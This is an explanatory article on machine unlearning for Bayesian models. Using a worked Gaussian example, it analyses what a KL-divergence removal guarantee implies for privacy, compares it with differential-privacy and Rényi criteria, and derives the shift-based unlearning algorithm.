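# Removing data by shifting a learned posterior: what a KL-divergence removal guarantee shows

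## What does it mean to remove data from a learned posterior?

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training examples from a trained model, ideally with much less computation than retraining. According to *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026), Cao and Yang formalised this goal in 2015 by requiring the updated model's outputs to follow the same distribution as those of a model trained from scratch without the deleted data.

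Much of the field deals with models that have one fixed set of parameters. A Bayesian model instead has a probability distribution over the parameter values that might be right, called the posterior, so removing data from it means changing that distribution. Fu, He and Tao (2022), in *Knowledge Removal in Sampling-Based Bayesian Inference*, proposed doing this by shifting the whole distribution, and they measured what remained of the deleted data with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Judging this method requires knowing the correct posterior after removal, which has an exact formula that is usually very hard to use.

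### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian inference starts from a prior $p(\theta)$, a distribution that expresses what one assumes about the parameters $\theta$ before seeing any data. The likelihood $p(z\mid\theta)$ is the probability of a data point $z$ if the parameters are $\theta$. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood of every example in a dataset $S$ of $N$ examples, and rescaling so that the total probability is one, gives the posterior:

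$$p(\theta\mid S)=\frac{p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(z_i\mid\theta)}{\int p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(z_i\mid\theta)\,d\theta}$$

In the simplest case, we estimate one unknown number $\theta$ from $N=1000$ measurements with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. We use a flat prior, which favours no value of $\theta$ in advance. The posterior is then a Gaussian centred on the average of the measurements, with variance $1/N$. If that average is 0, the full-data posterior is $\mathcal N(0,\,0.001)$, which has mean 0, variance 0.001 and a standard deviation of about 0.03.

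Now suppose that $m=100$ of the measurements must be deleted, and that their average is 2. This batch is unusual, because the average of 100 ordinary measurements would rarely be more than about 0.2 from the true value. Perhaps one faulty instrument produced all of them. The thousand measurements sum to 0 and the deleted ones sum to 200, so the other 900 sum to −200 and average −0.2222. Training on those 900 alone would give the retained-data posterior, $\mathcal N(-0.2222,\,0.00111)$. Its centre is further left, and it is slightly wider because 900 measurements determine $\theta$ less precisely than 1000 do.

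### How posteriors are computed

The formula's denominator is an integral over every possible value of the parameters. This integral is easy to compute for one Gaussian unknown, but it has no closed form for a neural network, so practitioners use two main kinds of approximation.

Variational inference searches a family of manageable distributions for the member $q$ with the smallest KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior. A common choice of family is Gaussians with a separate mean and variance for each parameter. The divergence can't be computed directly because the posterior is unknown. *Variational Bayesian Unlearning* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2020) describes the standard solution, which is to maximise the average log-likelihood of the data under $q$ minus the KL divergence from $q$ to the prior. This objective equals a constant minus the divergence from $q$ to the posterior, so maximising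 it minimises that divergence and gives an explicit formula for an approximate posterior.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) produces no formula. It runs a random walk through parameter space, designed so that the walk visits each region as often as the posterior says it should, and keeps the visited points as samples. Classical versions go through the whole dataset at every step. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, cut that cost with an update that looks at only $n$ examples at a time:

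$$\Delta\theta_t=\frac{\epsilon_t}{2}\Big(\nabla\log p(\theta_t)+\frac{N}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\log p(z_{ti}\mid\theta_t)\Big)+\eta_t,\qquad \eta_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\epsilon_t)$$

The bracket estimates the uphill direction of the log-posterior from a small batch, scaled up by $N/n$ to represent the full dataset. Without the added noise $\eta_t$, this would be ordinary stochastic optimisation and $\theta$ would settle on a single best value. Batch sampling also adds noise, but its variance shrinks with $\epsilon_t^2$, while that of $\eta_t$ shrinks only with $\epsilon_t$. With small enough steps, $\eta_t$ therefore dominates and the updates behave like Langevin dynamics, a physical process whose equilibrium is the posterior. The step sizes must fall towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite; otherwise $\theta$ could stall before reaching regions of high posterior probability.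 In the measurement example, the bracket reduces to $N$ times the difference between the batch average and $\theta$. The data pull $\theta$ towards 0, the noise spreads it out, and the two effects balance at a variance of about 0.001.

Training produces a list of parameter vectors, each influenced by every training example, so deleting vectors from the list cannot remove an example's influence.

### Why delete, and what counts as success

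The legal pressure to remove data comes largely from the right to erasure in Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. A person can invoke this right on any of six grounds, such as unlawful processing or the withdrawal of consent. Five exceptions limit it, including freedom of expression and the defence of legal claims. It is among the data rights that people exercise most often, according to *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators.

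Shrishak (2025) argues that models often memorise their training data, so applying the right to a trained model requires erasing the data's influence on the model as well as the stored records. The EDPB commissioned this report, *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, but does not necessarily endorse it. Besides privacy, Nguyen and colleagues also consider data that turn out to be malicious or anomalous, which is closer to the faulty instrument above.

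The surest method is to discard the model and train a new one on the retained data. Shrishak says this method gives effect to the right and is workable for small models. For large models, retraining is prohibitively expensive if requests keep arriving, and the developer must still have the training data. Retraining therefore serves mostly as the standard for judging other methods. *Position* (2026) includes this standard in its definition of the field, which lets researchers choose among several measures of distance but requires them to measure the distance to a model retrained without the deleted data.

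Exact unlearning reaches that target fully, with less computation than full retraining. The best-known scheme, SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated"), splits the data into separate shards, trains a submodel on each and combines their predictions. A deletion then requires retraining only the submodel whose shard held the deleted example. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that exact methods typically depend on a special training procedure, so they do not help with a foundation model already pretrained in the usual way. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model until it is close enough to the retrained one. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Unlearning*, distinguish the two approaches by a distance between distributions, such as KL divergence, which is zero for exact unlearning and below a tolerable threshold for approximate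 unlearning.

The comparison is between distributions because training is random. Batches are shuffled, so two retrainings on identical data give different parameters. Shrishak treats this as a reason to doubt the retraining standard altogether. This objection is much weaker under the definition that *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) describes, which compares the distribution of models that unlearning can produce with the distribution that retraining can produce. Randomness is less of a problem still for a Bayesian model, because the prior and the retained data completely determine the retained-data posterior, even though the sampler's run is random.

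### The KL divergence

For two densities $q$ and $p$, the KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two, taken under the first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb E_{\theta\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta)}\right]$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For two Gaussians in one dimension the average works out to

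$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)\,\|\,\mathcal N(\mu_2,\sigma_2^2)\big)=\ln\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}+\frac{\sigma_1^2+(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{2\sigma_2^2}-\frac12$$

With the full-data posterior as the first argument and the retained-data posterior as the second, the KL divergence before any unlearning is 22.22 nats. Nearly all of it comes from the distance between the means, which contributes 22.222. The logarithm adds 0.053, the ratio of variances adds 0.450, and the formula subtracts a half. The means differ by 0.22, which is seven standard deviations of the full-data posterior.

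KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. For the same pair, it is 24.69 nats with the retained-data posterior first, because the narrower full-data posterior assigns even less probability to the region where the retained-data posterior is concentrated.

### Deletion by division

Write $S'$ for the deleted data and $S\setminus S'$ for the retained data. Suppose, as most models do, that the examples are independent of one another once $\theta$ is known. Then the product of likelihoods in the posterior splits into a part for the retained data and a part for the deleted data. The prior times the retained part is, up to a constant, the retained-data posterior. So the full-data posterior is the retained-data posterior multiplied by the likelihood of the deleted data, and one can undo the multiplication:

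$$p(\theta\mid S\setminus S')=\frac{p(\theta\mid S)\;p(S'\mid S\setminus S')}{p(S'\mid\theta)}\;\propto\;\frac{p(\theta\mid S)}{p(S'\mid\theta)}$$

The factor $p(S'\mid S\setminus S')$ does not depend on $\theta$, so normalizing the distribution accounts for it. Nguyen and colleagues call recovering the posterior $p(\theta\mid S\setminus S')$ exact Bayesian unlearning.

In the measurement example the full-data posterior is proportional to $e^{-500\theta^2}$ and the likelihood of the deleted batch to $e^{-50(\theta-2)^2}$. Dividing subtracts the exponents:

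$$-500\,\theta^2+50(\theta-2)^2=-450\,(\theta+0.2222)^2+\text{constant}$$

That is the exponent of a Gaussian with mean −0.2222 and variance 1/900, which is exactly the retained-data posterior, calculated without using the 900 retained measurements.

Montcho, Rue and Filippone (2026), in *Coherent Information Deletion*, showed that division is also the best possible rule in an information-theoretic sense. They start from a 1988 result of Arnold Zellner, who set up an account of the information entering and leaving a statistical update and proved that Bayes' theorem is the one rule that balances it. Montcho and colleagues run the account backwards. The input is the information in the full-data posterior and in the full dataset, less the contribution of the deleted data. The output is the information in a candidate distribution $q$ and in the retained dataset. The difference is the information-deletion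 loss:

$$\Delta(q)=\mathbb E_q\big[\log q(\theta)+\log p(S\setminus S')\big]-\mathbb E_q\big[\log p(\theta\mid S)+\log p(S)-\log p(S'\mid\theta)\big]$$

Bayes' theorem reduces all of this to a single term, the KL divergence from $q$ to the divided and rescaled posterior. A KL divergence is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so the divided posterior is the unique minimiser, with zero loss. The theorem assumes that the quotient has a finite total, so that it can be rescaled. It does not need the independence assumption, because for dependent data one can divide by the likelihood of the deleted data given both $\theta$ and the retained data.

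Montcho and colleagues have a second argument, which does not assume a KL divergence. This makes it less open to the objection that the account mirrors Bayes' theorem by construction and so builds in its answer. The argument concerns generalised Bayesian updating, in which a loss function replaces the likelihood. They require that deleting one batch and then another give the same result as deleting both at once. Within a broad class of divergences, that requirement alone implies that the penalty for moving away from the current posterior is a KL divergence, up to a scale factor. If the scale is set so that deletion exactly reverses learning, the rule again returns the distribution that the retained data would have given.

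### Where division breaks down

Division is easy when the parameters take only a few discrete values, or when the prior is conjugate to the likelihood, as with Gaussians. In other cases, we rarely have the exact posterior.

Dividing the true full-data posterior by the deleted data's likelihood removes that likelihood exactly, because the posterior contains it as a factor. A variational approximation may not contain that factor. Rawat, Requeima and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Pitfalls of Bayesian Unlearning*, note that the division can then give a proper but wrong distribution, or a quotient that no rescaling can turn into a distribution. The measurement example shows both outcomes if we deliberately make the fit wrong. If the approximate posterior has the right centre but half the right variance, 0.0005, division gives a mean of −0.105, which has moved less than half as far as it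 should. If its variance is instead twenty times too large, at 0.02, it exceeds the variance in $\theta$ of the deleted batch's likelihood, which is 0.01, and the quotient grows without limit in both directions.

Errors of the first type are more likely in practice. Nguyen and colleagues explain that variational fits tend to underestimate the variance, since the fitting criterion penalises $q$ heavily for covering regions where the posterior is nearly zero but only slightly for missing regions where it is not. The optimiser also draws few samples from the tails of $q$, so it has little information about them. The likelihood of the deleted data can be tiny in those tails, and dividing by it magnifies any error there. *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints* (2025) starts from the same division formula for image generators, but the result is intractable, so the paper uses a Gaussian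 approximation to it.

MCMC produces samples, with no density to divide. The usual substitute is importance sampling, which keeps the samples but weights each one by the inverse of the likelihood it gives to the deleted data. As *Post-stratified importance sampling* (Yao and Tikhonov, 2026) describes, statisticians routinely do this to estimate how well a model predicts a single left-out point. It can work well for one unremarkable point, but it fails for the batch of 100. Only about one in a trillion samples from the full-data posterior would fall as far left as the centre of the retained-data posterior, so a handful of extreme samples would carry almost all the weight. Yao and Tikhonov note that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the discrepancy between the two distributions, and therefore exponentially with the number of parameters when the discrepancy grows in proportion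 to it.

The weights can also have infinite variance, which makes the usual error estimates meaningless. *Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation approximations for Gaussian latent variable models* (2014) attributes this risk to the full-data posterior, which is likely to be narrower and have thinner tails than the posterior without the left-out point. For Gaussians, the weights have infinite variance when the target's variance is at least twice that of the distribution the samples came from. In the measurement example, deleting half the data or more causes this.

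Weighting only changes how much each existing sample counts. If few samples lie where the retained-data posterior has its mass, the samples themselves have to move.

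## How does a KL criterion measure removal, and what does its number mean?

Moving the samples helps only if they end up close to where retraining would have put them. Fu and colleagues measure this closeness by the KL divergence from the processed posterior, the distribution the unlearning algorithm produces, to the retained-data posterior. The idea comes from research on ordinary neural networks, where researchers worried that someone could recover deleted data from a model's weights.

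### Readout functions

In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) considered an attacker who has the model's weights, since nobody knew how much could be recovered from its outputs alone. The attacker computes a "readout function" $f$ of the weights. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Unseen Threat* that $f$ might be a test of whether an example was in the training data, the model's accuracy, or the time it takes to relearn the deleted data.

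Write $U(w)$ for the weights after unlearning. Golatkar and colleagues call $U$ optimal for $f$ if there is a second function $U_0$, which does not depend on the deleted data, such that

$$\mathrm{KL}\Big(P\big(f(U(w))\mid S\big)\,\Big\|\,P\big(f(U_0(w))\mid S\setminus S'\big)\Big)=0$$

The first distribution comes from training on all the data and then unlearning, and the second comes from training on the retained data alone. The condition on $U_0$ is needed because, if $U_0$ could use the deleted data, one could leave the model unchanged, let $U_0$ retrain on the full dataset, and reach a KL divergence of zero without removing anything.

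A divergence above zero still limits what the attacker can learn. Suppose the deleted data are random and $Y$ is some attribute of them, such as whether a certain person appears in the photographs. Golatkar and colleagues prove that the mutual information between $Y$ and the readout, which measures how much the readout reveals about $Y$, is at most the average of this divergence over the possible deleted datasets. This holds because mutual information is an average KL divergence from the readout's distribution given the deleted data to its overall distribution. Replacing the overall distribution with any other fixed one, such as the retrained model's readout distribution, cannot lower the average.

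A defender rarely knows which readout an attacker will choose, but the data-processing inequality covers every choice. For any function $f$ of the weights, the divergence between the two readout distributions is at most the divergence between the two weight distributions. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves this for a family of divergences that includes KL. Intuitively, a readout can map different weights to the same output, which may reduce a difference between the distributions but cannot create one.

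The measurement example shows how much of the KL divergence a readout can lose. Suppose the readout is a yes-or-no answer to whether $\theta$ is greater than −0.108, which is about halfway between the two centres. The answer is yes for 99.97% of samples from the full-data posterior and 0.03% of samples from the retained-data posterior. The KL divergence between the two distributions of answers is 8.0 nats, compared with 22.22 for the posteriors themselves, even though the answer almost always identifies which posterior a sample came from.

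A bound on the weights therefore covers every readout, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Hsu and colleagues describe a less demanding practice of comparing outputs from only some readouts, which protects only against those readouts. In *Forgetting Outside the Box*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto later bounded how much each query reveals to an attacker who sees only a network's inputs and outputs. In *Second-Order Information Matters*, Gu, Sultana and colleagues (2024) applied the weight-based criterion to language models.

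For ordinary networks there is a technical obstacle. Training with a fixed random seed produces a single weight vector, and the KL divergence between two different fixed points is infinite. Golatkar and colleagues get round this by adding Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$ to both models. If $h(w)$ is the unlearned weight vector before the noise and $w'$ is the retrained one from the same seed, the divergence is at most

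$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(h(w)-w')^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(w)-w')\big]$$

where the average is over seeds. Enough noise brings this as close to zero as one likes, but it also ruins the model, so they minimise the loss on the retained data plus a multiple of the divergence. In one illustration they report that less than 1 nat of information about the deleted data remains accessible. That is small but not negligible, since the complete answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question is worth $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. A Bayesian posterior is already spread out, so the KL divergence can be finite without added noise.

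### Epsilon-knowledge removal

Fu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference Forgetting*, turned the idea into a definition for Bayesian models, covering both variational inference and MCMC. An algorithm performs "ε-certified knowledge removal" if, for any subset $S'$ of the training data,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat p_S^{-S'}\,\big\|\,\hat p_{S\setminus S'}\big)\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\hat p_S^{-S'}$ is the processed posterior, and $\hat p_{S\setminus S'}$ is the distribution the same inference method would have produced from the retained data. The 2022 paper kept the inequality but shortened the name to "ε-knowledge removal".

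The definition sets no upper limit on ε. In the measurement example, an algorithm that does nothing satisfies it for that deletion with $\varepsilon=22.22$. A claim of ε-knowledge removal therefore means little without the value of ε and an explanation of what that value permits.

The earlier criterion, from Golatkar and colleagues, allows the comparison model to be any function of a model that never saw the deleted data. A network whose weights are all set to a constant therefore passes, which is correct for privacy because a constant reveals nothing. The Bayesian definition instead requires comparison with the retained-data posterior itself. If an algorithm discarded all the data and always returned $\mathcal N(0,1)$ for the unknown number in the measurement example, its output would hold no information about the deleted batch, but the KL divergence from that output to the retained-data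 posterior would be about 468 nats.

So ε reflects both traces of the deleted data and damage to what the model learned from the rest. A small ε rules out both, but a large ε could come from either, so it is poor evidence that the deleted data are still recoverable.

### Why the processed posterior comes first

Both groups put the processed distribution first in the KL divergence, and this order matters a lot. Suppose one unlearning run in 100 returns a model that retraining could never have produced, while the other 99 match retraining perfectly. Anyone who receives the bad model knows that it didn't come from retraining.

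If the processed distribution comes first, the KL divergence averages the log-ratio over processed models. For 1% of these models, the denominator of the log-ratio is zero, so the divergence is infinite by the usual convention, given for example in *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010). If the retrained distribution comes first, the average is over retrained models, none of which lies in the telltale region. Outside that region, the retrained density is $1/0.99$ times the processed density, so the same failure gives a divergence of only $-\ln 0.99$, about 0.01 nats.

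The opposite mistake reverses the two values. If the processed posterior misses a region that contains 1% of retrained models, and matches retraining elsewhere, the criterion gives 0.01 nats and the reversed divergence is infinite. If the missing region contained half of the retrained models, the criterion would still give only 0.69 nats. This mistake is less of a privacy problem, because every processed model could have come from retraining, although an attacker who received a model from the missing region would know that it had been retrained. It is more of a problem for the model's quality, since a posterior that is too narrow makes the model overconfident.

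The bound on mutual information supports the same order of arguments in the KL divergence. Its proof averages over the distribution of the processed model, which is what the attacker sees, and would not work with the order reversed.

### What epsilon allows an attacker to do

One can translate nats into a guessing game. A fair coin decides whether the attacker receives a processed model or a retrained one, and the attacker must guess which. Give the attacker unlimited computing power and exact knowledge of both distributions. The best possible success rate is then

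$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,d_{TV},\qquad d_{TV}(p,q)=\sup_{T}\big(p(T)-q(T)\big)$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set $T$ of models. It runs from 0, when guessing is all one can do, to 1, when the attacker is always right.

Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, sets out two ways to bound this distance. Pinsker's inequality is the better known:

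$$d_{TV}\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

The proof reduces each model to a yes-or-no variable that records whether the model is in an arbitrary set $T$. A short calculation shows that twice the squared difference in the probability of "yes" is at most the KL divergence between the two resulting distributions. By the data-processing inequality, that divergence is at most the divergence between the full distributions. Since this holds for every $T$, it holds for the set where the two probabilities differ most.

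Pinsker's bound exceeds 1 once the KL divergence is above 2 nats, so it then excludes nothing. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound does not have this defect:

$$d_{TV}\le\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$$

The Bretagnolle–Huber bound on total variation distance stays below 1 whenever the KL divergence is finite. It is looser than Pinsker's bound for small divergences, by a factor of at most $\sqrt2$, and tighter above about 1.6 nats.

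Three values from the measurement example show what the bounds mean in practice: 22.22 nats before any unlearning, 0.22 nats after the approximate shift by Fu and colleagues' algorithm, and 0.0027 nats after the best possible shift. All the distributions here are Gaussian, so one can also calculate the attacker's true success rate and compare it with the bound.

| KL divergence (nats) | Tighter bound on total variation | Attacker is right at most | Best attacker is actually right |
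|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0027 | 0.037 (Pinsker) | 51.8% | 51.3% |
| 0.22 | 0.33 (Pinsker) | 67% | 63% |
| 22.22 | about $1-10^{-10}$ (Bretagnolle–Huber) | almost 100% | 99.97% |

At 0.0027 nats the attacker does hardly better than a coin flip, and at 0.22 nats the attacker has a modest advantage. At 22.22 nats the bound is still below 1 but gives no useful protection, and the attacker is wrong only about three times in 10,000.

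These figures are for one sample of $\theta$, but MCMC produces many. KL divergences add up across independent samples, a property Canonne uses to count the tosses needed to detect a biased coin. A thousand independent samples at 0.0027 nats each come to 2.7 nats, for which the Bretagnolle–Huber bound caps the attacker's accuracy at 98%. The actual accuracy is about 88%, because a thousand samples let the attacker estimate the distribution's spread well enough to notice that it is slightly too small. Anyone who quotes ε should therefore also state how many samples the user will receive.

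A small KL divergence guarantees that the attacker does badly on average, but a large one does not guarantee that the attacker succeeds. In the example with one bad run in 100, the KL divergence is infinite even though the total variation distance is only 0.01.

### An average can hide rare leaks

Now change that example a little. Suppose one processed model in 1000 falls in a region to which retraining gives probability $e^{-50}$, which is tiny but not zero. Everywhere else the two distributions have the same shape. The KL divergence is

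$$0.001\,\ln\frac{0.001}{e^{-50}}+0.999\,\ln\frac{0.999}{1-e^{-50}}\approx 0.0431-0.0010=0.042$$

In the rare case, the log-ratio is 43 nats. The leaked model is about $5\times10^{18}$ times more likely to have come from unlearning than from retraining, so an attacker who receives it can be practically certain that it came from unlearning. But this happens only once in a thousand runs, and multiplying 43 by 0.001 gives 0.043 nats, which looks harmless and is less than a fifth of the 0.22 nats that the approximate shift leaves in the measurement example.

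Two Gaussians of equal variance whose means differ by 0.29 standard deviations also have a KL divergence of 0.042 nats. In this case, every model gives the attacker a slight hint, and the best guess is right about 56% of the time. In the rare-leak case, the best guess is right 50.05% of the time, so that case looks safer by this measure, even though one user in a thousand gets no protection. Neither ε nor the attacker's average success rate shows whether the risk is spread across all users or concentrated in a few.

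The same calculation can be reversed to find how common such leaks could be for a given ε. If retraining reaches a region with probability $e^{-50}$, a KL divergence of 0.22 nats is compatible with a leak in about one model in 200, and 0.0027 nats with a leak in about one in 15,000. The lower rate may be acceptable for a company that handles a few deletion requests a year, but it is harder to accept for a service that handles millions.

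### Criteria that limit the worst case

Other definitions of unlearning put a limit on the log-ratio itself. They come from differential privacy, a framework that restricts how much one person's record can change the distribution of an algorithm's output. Guo and colleagues, in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019), adapted it to deletion. In the two-sided form that Hsu and colleagues use, an algorithm satisfies $(\epsilon,\delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $T$ of models,

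$$e^{-\epsilon}\big(\Pr[Y\in T]-\delta\big)\le\Pr[X\in T]\le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[Y\in T]+\delta$$

where $X$ is the unlearned model and $Y$ the retrained one. The letter $\epsilon$ now has a different meaning. In ε-knowledge removal it bounds an average log-ratio. Here it bounds the log-ratio for every set of models, apart from an allowance of $\delta$, and setting both parameters to zero gives exact unlearning.

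This definition reveals the rare leak clearly if $\delta$ is small. With $\delta=10^{-6}$, the leaked models force $\epsilon$ to be at least 43, but $\delta=0.001$ is large enough to cover the whole leak, so $\epsilon$ can be zero. Mironov (2017) warns in *Rényi Differential Privacy* that a single pair $(\epsilon,\delta)$ does not show whether protection weakens gradually or collapses in the bad cases. The standard advice is to choose $\delta$ far below one over the number of people in the dataset.

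Neither criterion is always stronger than the other. If a thousandth of processed models lie where retraining gives probability zero, and the rest match, $(0,\,0.001)$-unlearning holds but the KL divergence is infinite. In the rare leak, by contrast, the KL divergence is small but $\epsilon$ is very large for any strict $\delta$.

Rényi divergence connects the two approaches. For an order $\alpha>1$ it is

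$$D_\alpha(P\|Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\log\,\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\left[\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

Raising the ratio to a power gives more weight to the models where it is large. As the order $\alpha$ falls to 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, it becomes the largest log-ratio. The divergence never decreases as $\alpha$ increases. For the rare leak, it is 0.042 nats at order 1, 0.71 at order 1.1, 36 at order 2 and 43 at infinite order. An algorithm satisfies $(\alpha,\rho)$-Rényi unlearning if the divergence of order $\alpha$ between the unlearned and retrained models is at most $\rho$.

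A bound on the Rényi divergence at any order above 1 implies a KL bound of the same size. The converse is false because, as Mironov notes, the KL divergence can be finite when the Rényi divergence is infinite at every order above 1.

### Why the conversion fails for KL

Mironov proved that a Rényi bound also gives an $(\epsilon,\delta)$ guarantee. In the language of unlearning, $(\alpha,\rho)$-Rényi unlearning implies $(\epsilon,\delta)$-unlearning for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, with

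$$\epsilon=\rho+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha-1}$$

provided that the Rényi bound holds in both directions, since the definition of $(\epsilon,\delta)$-unlearning is two-sided. The proof begins with a limit on how likely any set $T$ can be under $P$ when it is unlikely under $Q$:

$$P(T)\le\big(e^{\rho}\,Q(T)\big)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$$

If the right-hand side is at most $\delta$, the allowance $\delta$ alone bounds $P(T)$. If it is larger, $Q(T)$ cannot be very small, and rearranging shows that $P(T)$ is at most $e^{\rho}\,\delta^{-1/(\alpha-1)}\,Q(T)$. The logarithm of the factor multiplying $Q(T)$ gives the formula for $\epsilon$.

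As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the exponent $(\alpha-1)/\alpha$ goes to zero, so the upper bound on $P(T)$ rises towards 1 and restricts nothing. The second term in the formula goes to infinity. For $\delta=10^{-6}$, it adds 14 to $\epsilon$ at order 2, 138 at order 1.1 and 1382 at order 1.01, so even a KL divergence of nearly zero gives no guarantee through this formula. *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019) improves the formula but still divides by $\alpha-1$, and at order 1.01 the 1382 falls only to 1376.

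A different conversion does survive. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs of three conversion laws, and in one of them $\epsilon$ stays finite as $\alpha$ falls to 1. Its limit is

$$\epsilon=\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\delta}$$

When the processed posterior is the first argument of the KL divergence, this bound covers one side of the definition by limiting how much more likely a set of models can be after unlearning than after retraining. The bound is useful for fairly common events. A divergence of 0.0027 nats gives $\epsilon=0.027$ at $\delta=0.1$. At $\delta=10^{-6}$, it gives $\epsilon=2700$, which permits a likelihood ratio of $e^{2700}$ and therefore offers no protection.

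Better mathematics can do little about this. In the rare-leak example with $\delta=0.0005$, the law gives $\epsilon=84$, and the smallest $\epsilon$ that works is 42. *On f-Divergences* (2018) contains another inequality that starts from the KL divergence directly and reduces to the Bretagnolle–Huber bound when $\epsilon=0$. But it cannot bring $\delta$ below $1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$ at any $\epsilon$, and that limit is about 0.2 for a divergence of 0.22 nats. *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy* (2026) gets tighter results by combining Rényi bounds at many orders, including orders below 1, but a KL guarantee is only one of those bounds.

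What a KL value can miss depends on the shape of the distributions. For two Gaussians with equal variance, Mironov's formula gives a Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ equal to $\alpha$ times the KL divergence, so the KL value determines the Rényi divergence of every order. In the measurement example, the processed posterior after the best shift has the right centre but is slightly too narrow, and its density is never more than about 5% above that of the retained-data posterior. After the approximate shift, the ratio of the two densities never exceeds 10. These bounds rule out a rare leak of the kind described above in this example, but they come from the formulas for both densities, which MCMC on a neural network does not provide.

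## How does the shifting algorithm work?

Since MCMC gives samples but no formula to edit, Fu and colleagues edit the samples. They add the same vector $\delta$ to each one, which shifts the distribution without changing its shape. Unlearning then becomes an ordinary optimisation problem of finding the best $\delta$.

### Choosing the shift

Write $p_S$ for the full-data posterior and $p_{S\setminus S'}$ for the retained-data posterior. If every sample moves by $\delta$, the density at $\theta$ after the move is the old density at $\theta-\delta$. The best shift minimises the KL divergence from this shifted posterior to the retained-data posterior:

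$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(\cdot-\delta)\,\big\|\,p_{S\setminus S'}\big)$$

In this form the average runs over the shifted posterior. Moving both distributions back by $\delta$ leaves the divergence unchanged and gives $\mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\|\,p_{S\setminus S'}(\cdot+\delta))$, which is an average over samples that MCMC has already drawn. Bayes' theorem splits it into four terms:

$$\mathbb E\big[\log p(\theta\mid S)\big]+\log p(S\setminus S')-\mathbb E\big[\log p(S,\theta+\delta)\big]+\mathbb E\big[\log p(S'\mid\theta+\delta)\big]$$

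Here and below, $\mathbb E$ is the average over $\theta\sim p_S$. The first two terms do not contain $\delta$, so they do not affect where the minimum lies, and the algorithm can skip the intractable integral in the second.

The third term measures how badly the shifted samples fit the full dataset and the prior. Alone, it is smallest at $\delta=0$, since no shift can bring the full-data posterior closer to itself. Deletion adds the fourth term, the average log-likelihood of the deleted data after the shift. Minimising it makes the deleted data less likely, while the third term penalises shifts that worsen the fit to the remaining data and the prior.

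In the measurement example, apart from constants, the third term is $500\,\delta^2$, the fourth is $-50(\delta-2)^2$, and their sum is $450\,\delta^2+200\,\delta$. The sum has its minimum at $\delta=-0.2222$, which is exactly the difference between the centres of the two posteriors. For a neural network, the sum has no such simple expression. One could search for the minimum by gradient descent, but each step would involve the retained data and several parameter samples. Fu and colleagues instead estimate the minimiser with a single step.

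### Following the minimiser as the data lose weight

The single step comes from removing the deleted data gradually. Let $h(\delta,z)=-\mathbb E\log p(z\mid\theta+\delta)$ be the average loss on example $z$ after a shift, and let $F(\delta,S)$ be the sum of these losses over $S$ plus the matching term for the prior, $-\mathbb E\log p(\theta+\delta)$. Fu and colleagues introduce a variable $\tau$ that runs from 0 to −1:

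$$F_\tau(\delta)=F(\delta,S)+\tau\sum_{z\in S'}h(\delta,z)$$

Each deleted example has weight $1+\tau$, which is full weight at $\tau=0$ and no weight at $\tau=-1$. $F_{-1}$ is the original objective without its constants. Let $\hat\delta(\tau)$ be the shift that minimises $F_\tau$. Then $\hat\delta(0)=0$, and the aim is to find $\hat\delta(-1)$.

At a minimum the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla F(\hat\delta(\tau),S)+\tau\sum_{z\in S'}\nabla h(\hat\delta(\tau),z)=0$$

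Because this holds for every $\tau$ between −1 and 0, the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to $\tau$ is zero as well. The variable $\tau$ appears both as a factor and inside $\hat\delta(\tau)$, so the product and chain rules give

$$\Big(\nabla^2F+\tau\sum_{z\in S'}\nabla^2h\Big)\frac{d\hat\delta}{d\tau}+\sum_{z\in S'}\nabla h=0$$

where every derivative of $F$ and $h$ is taken at $\hat\delta(\tau)$. This technique, implicit differentiation, gives the slope of the path without a formula for the path itself. The bracket is the Hessian of $F_\tau$, the matrix of its second derivatives. If it has an inverse, then

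$$\frac{d\hat\delta}{d\tau}=-\Big(\nabla^2F+\tau\sum_{z\in S'}\nabla^2h\Big)^{-1}\sum_{z\in S'}\nabla h$$

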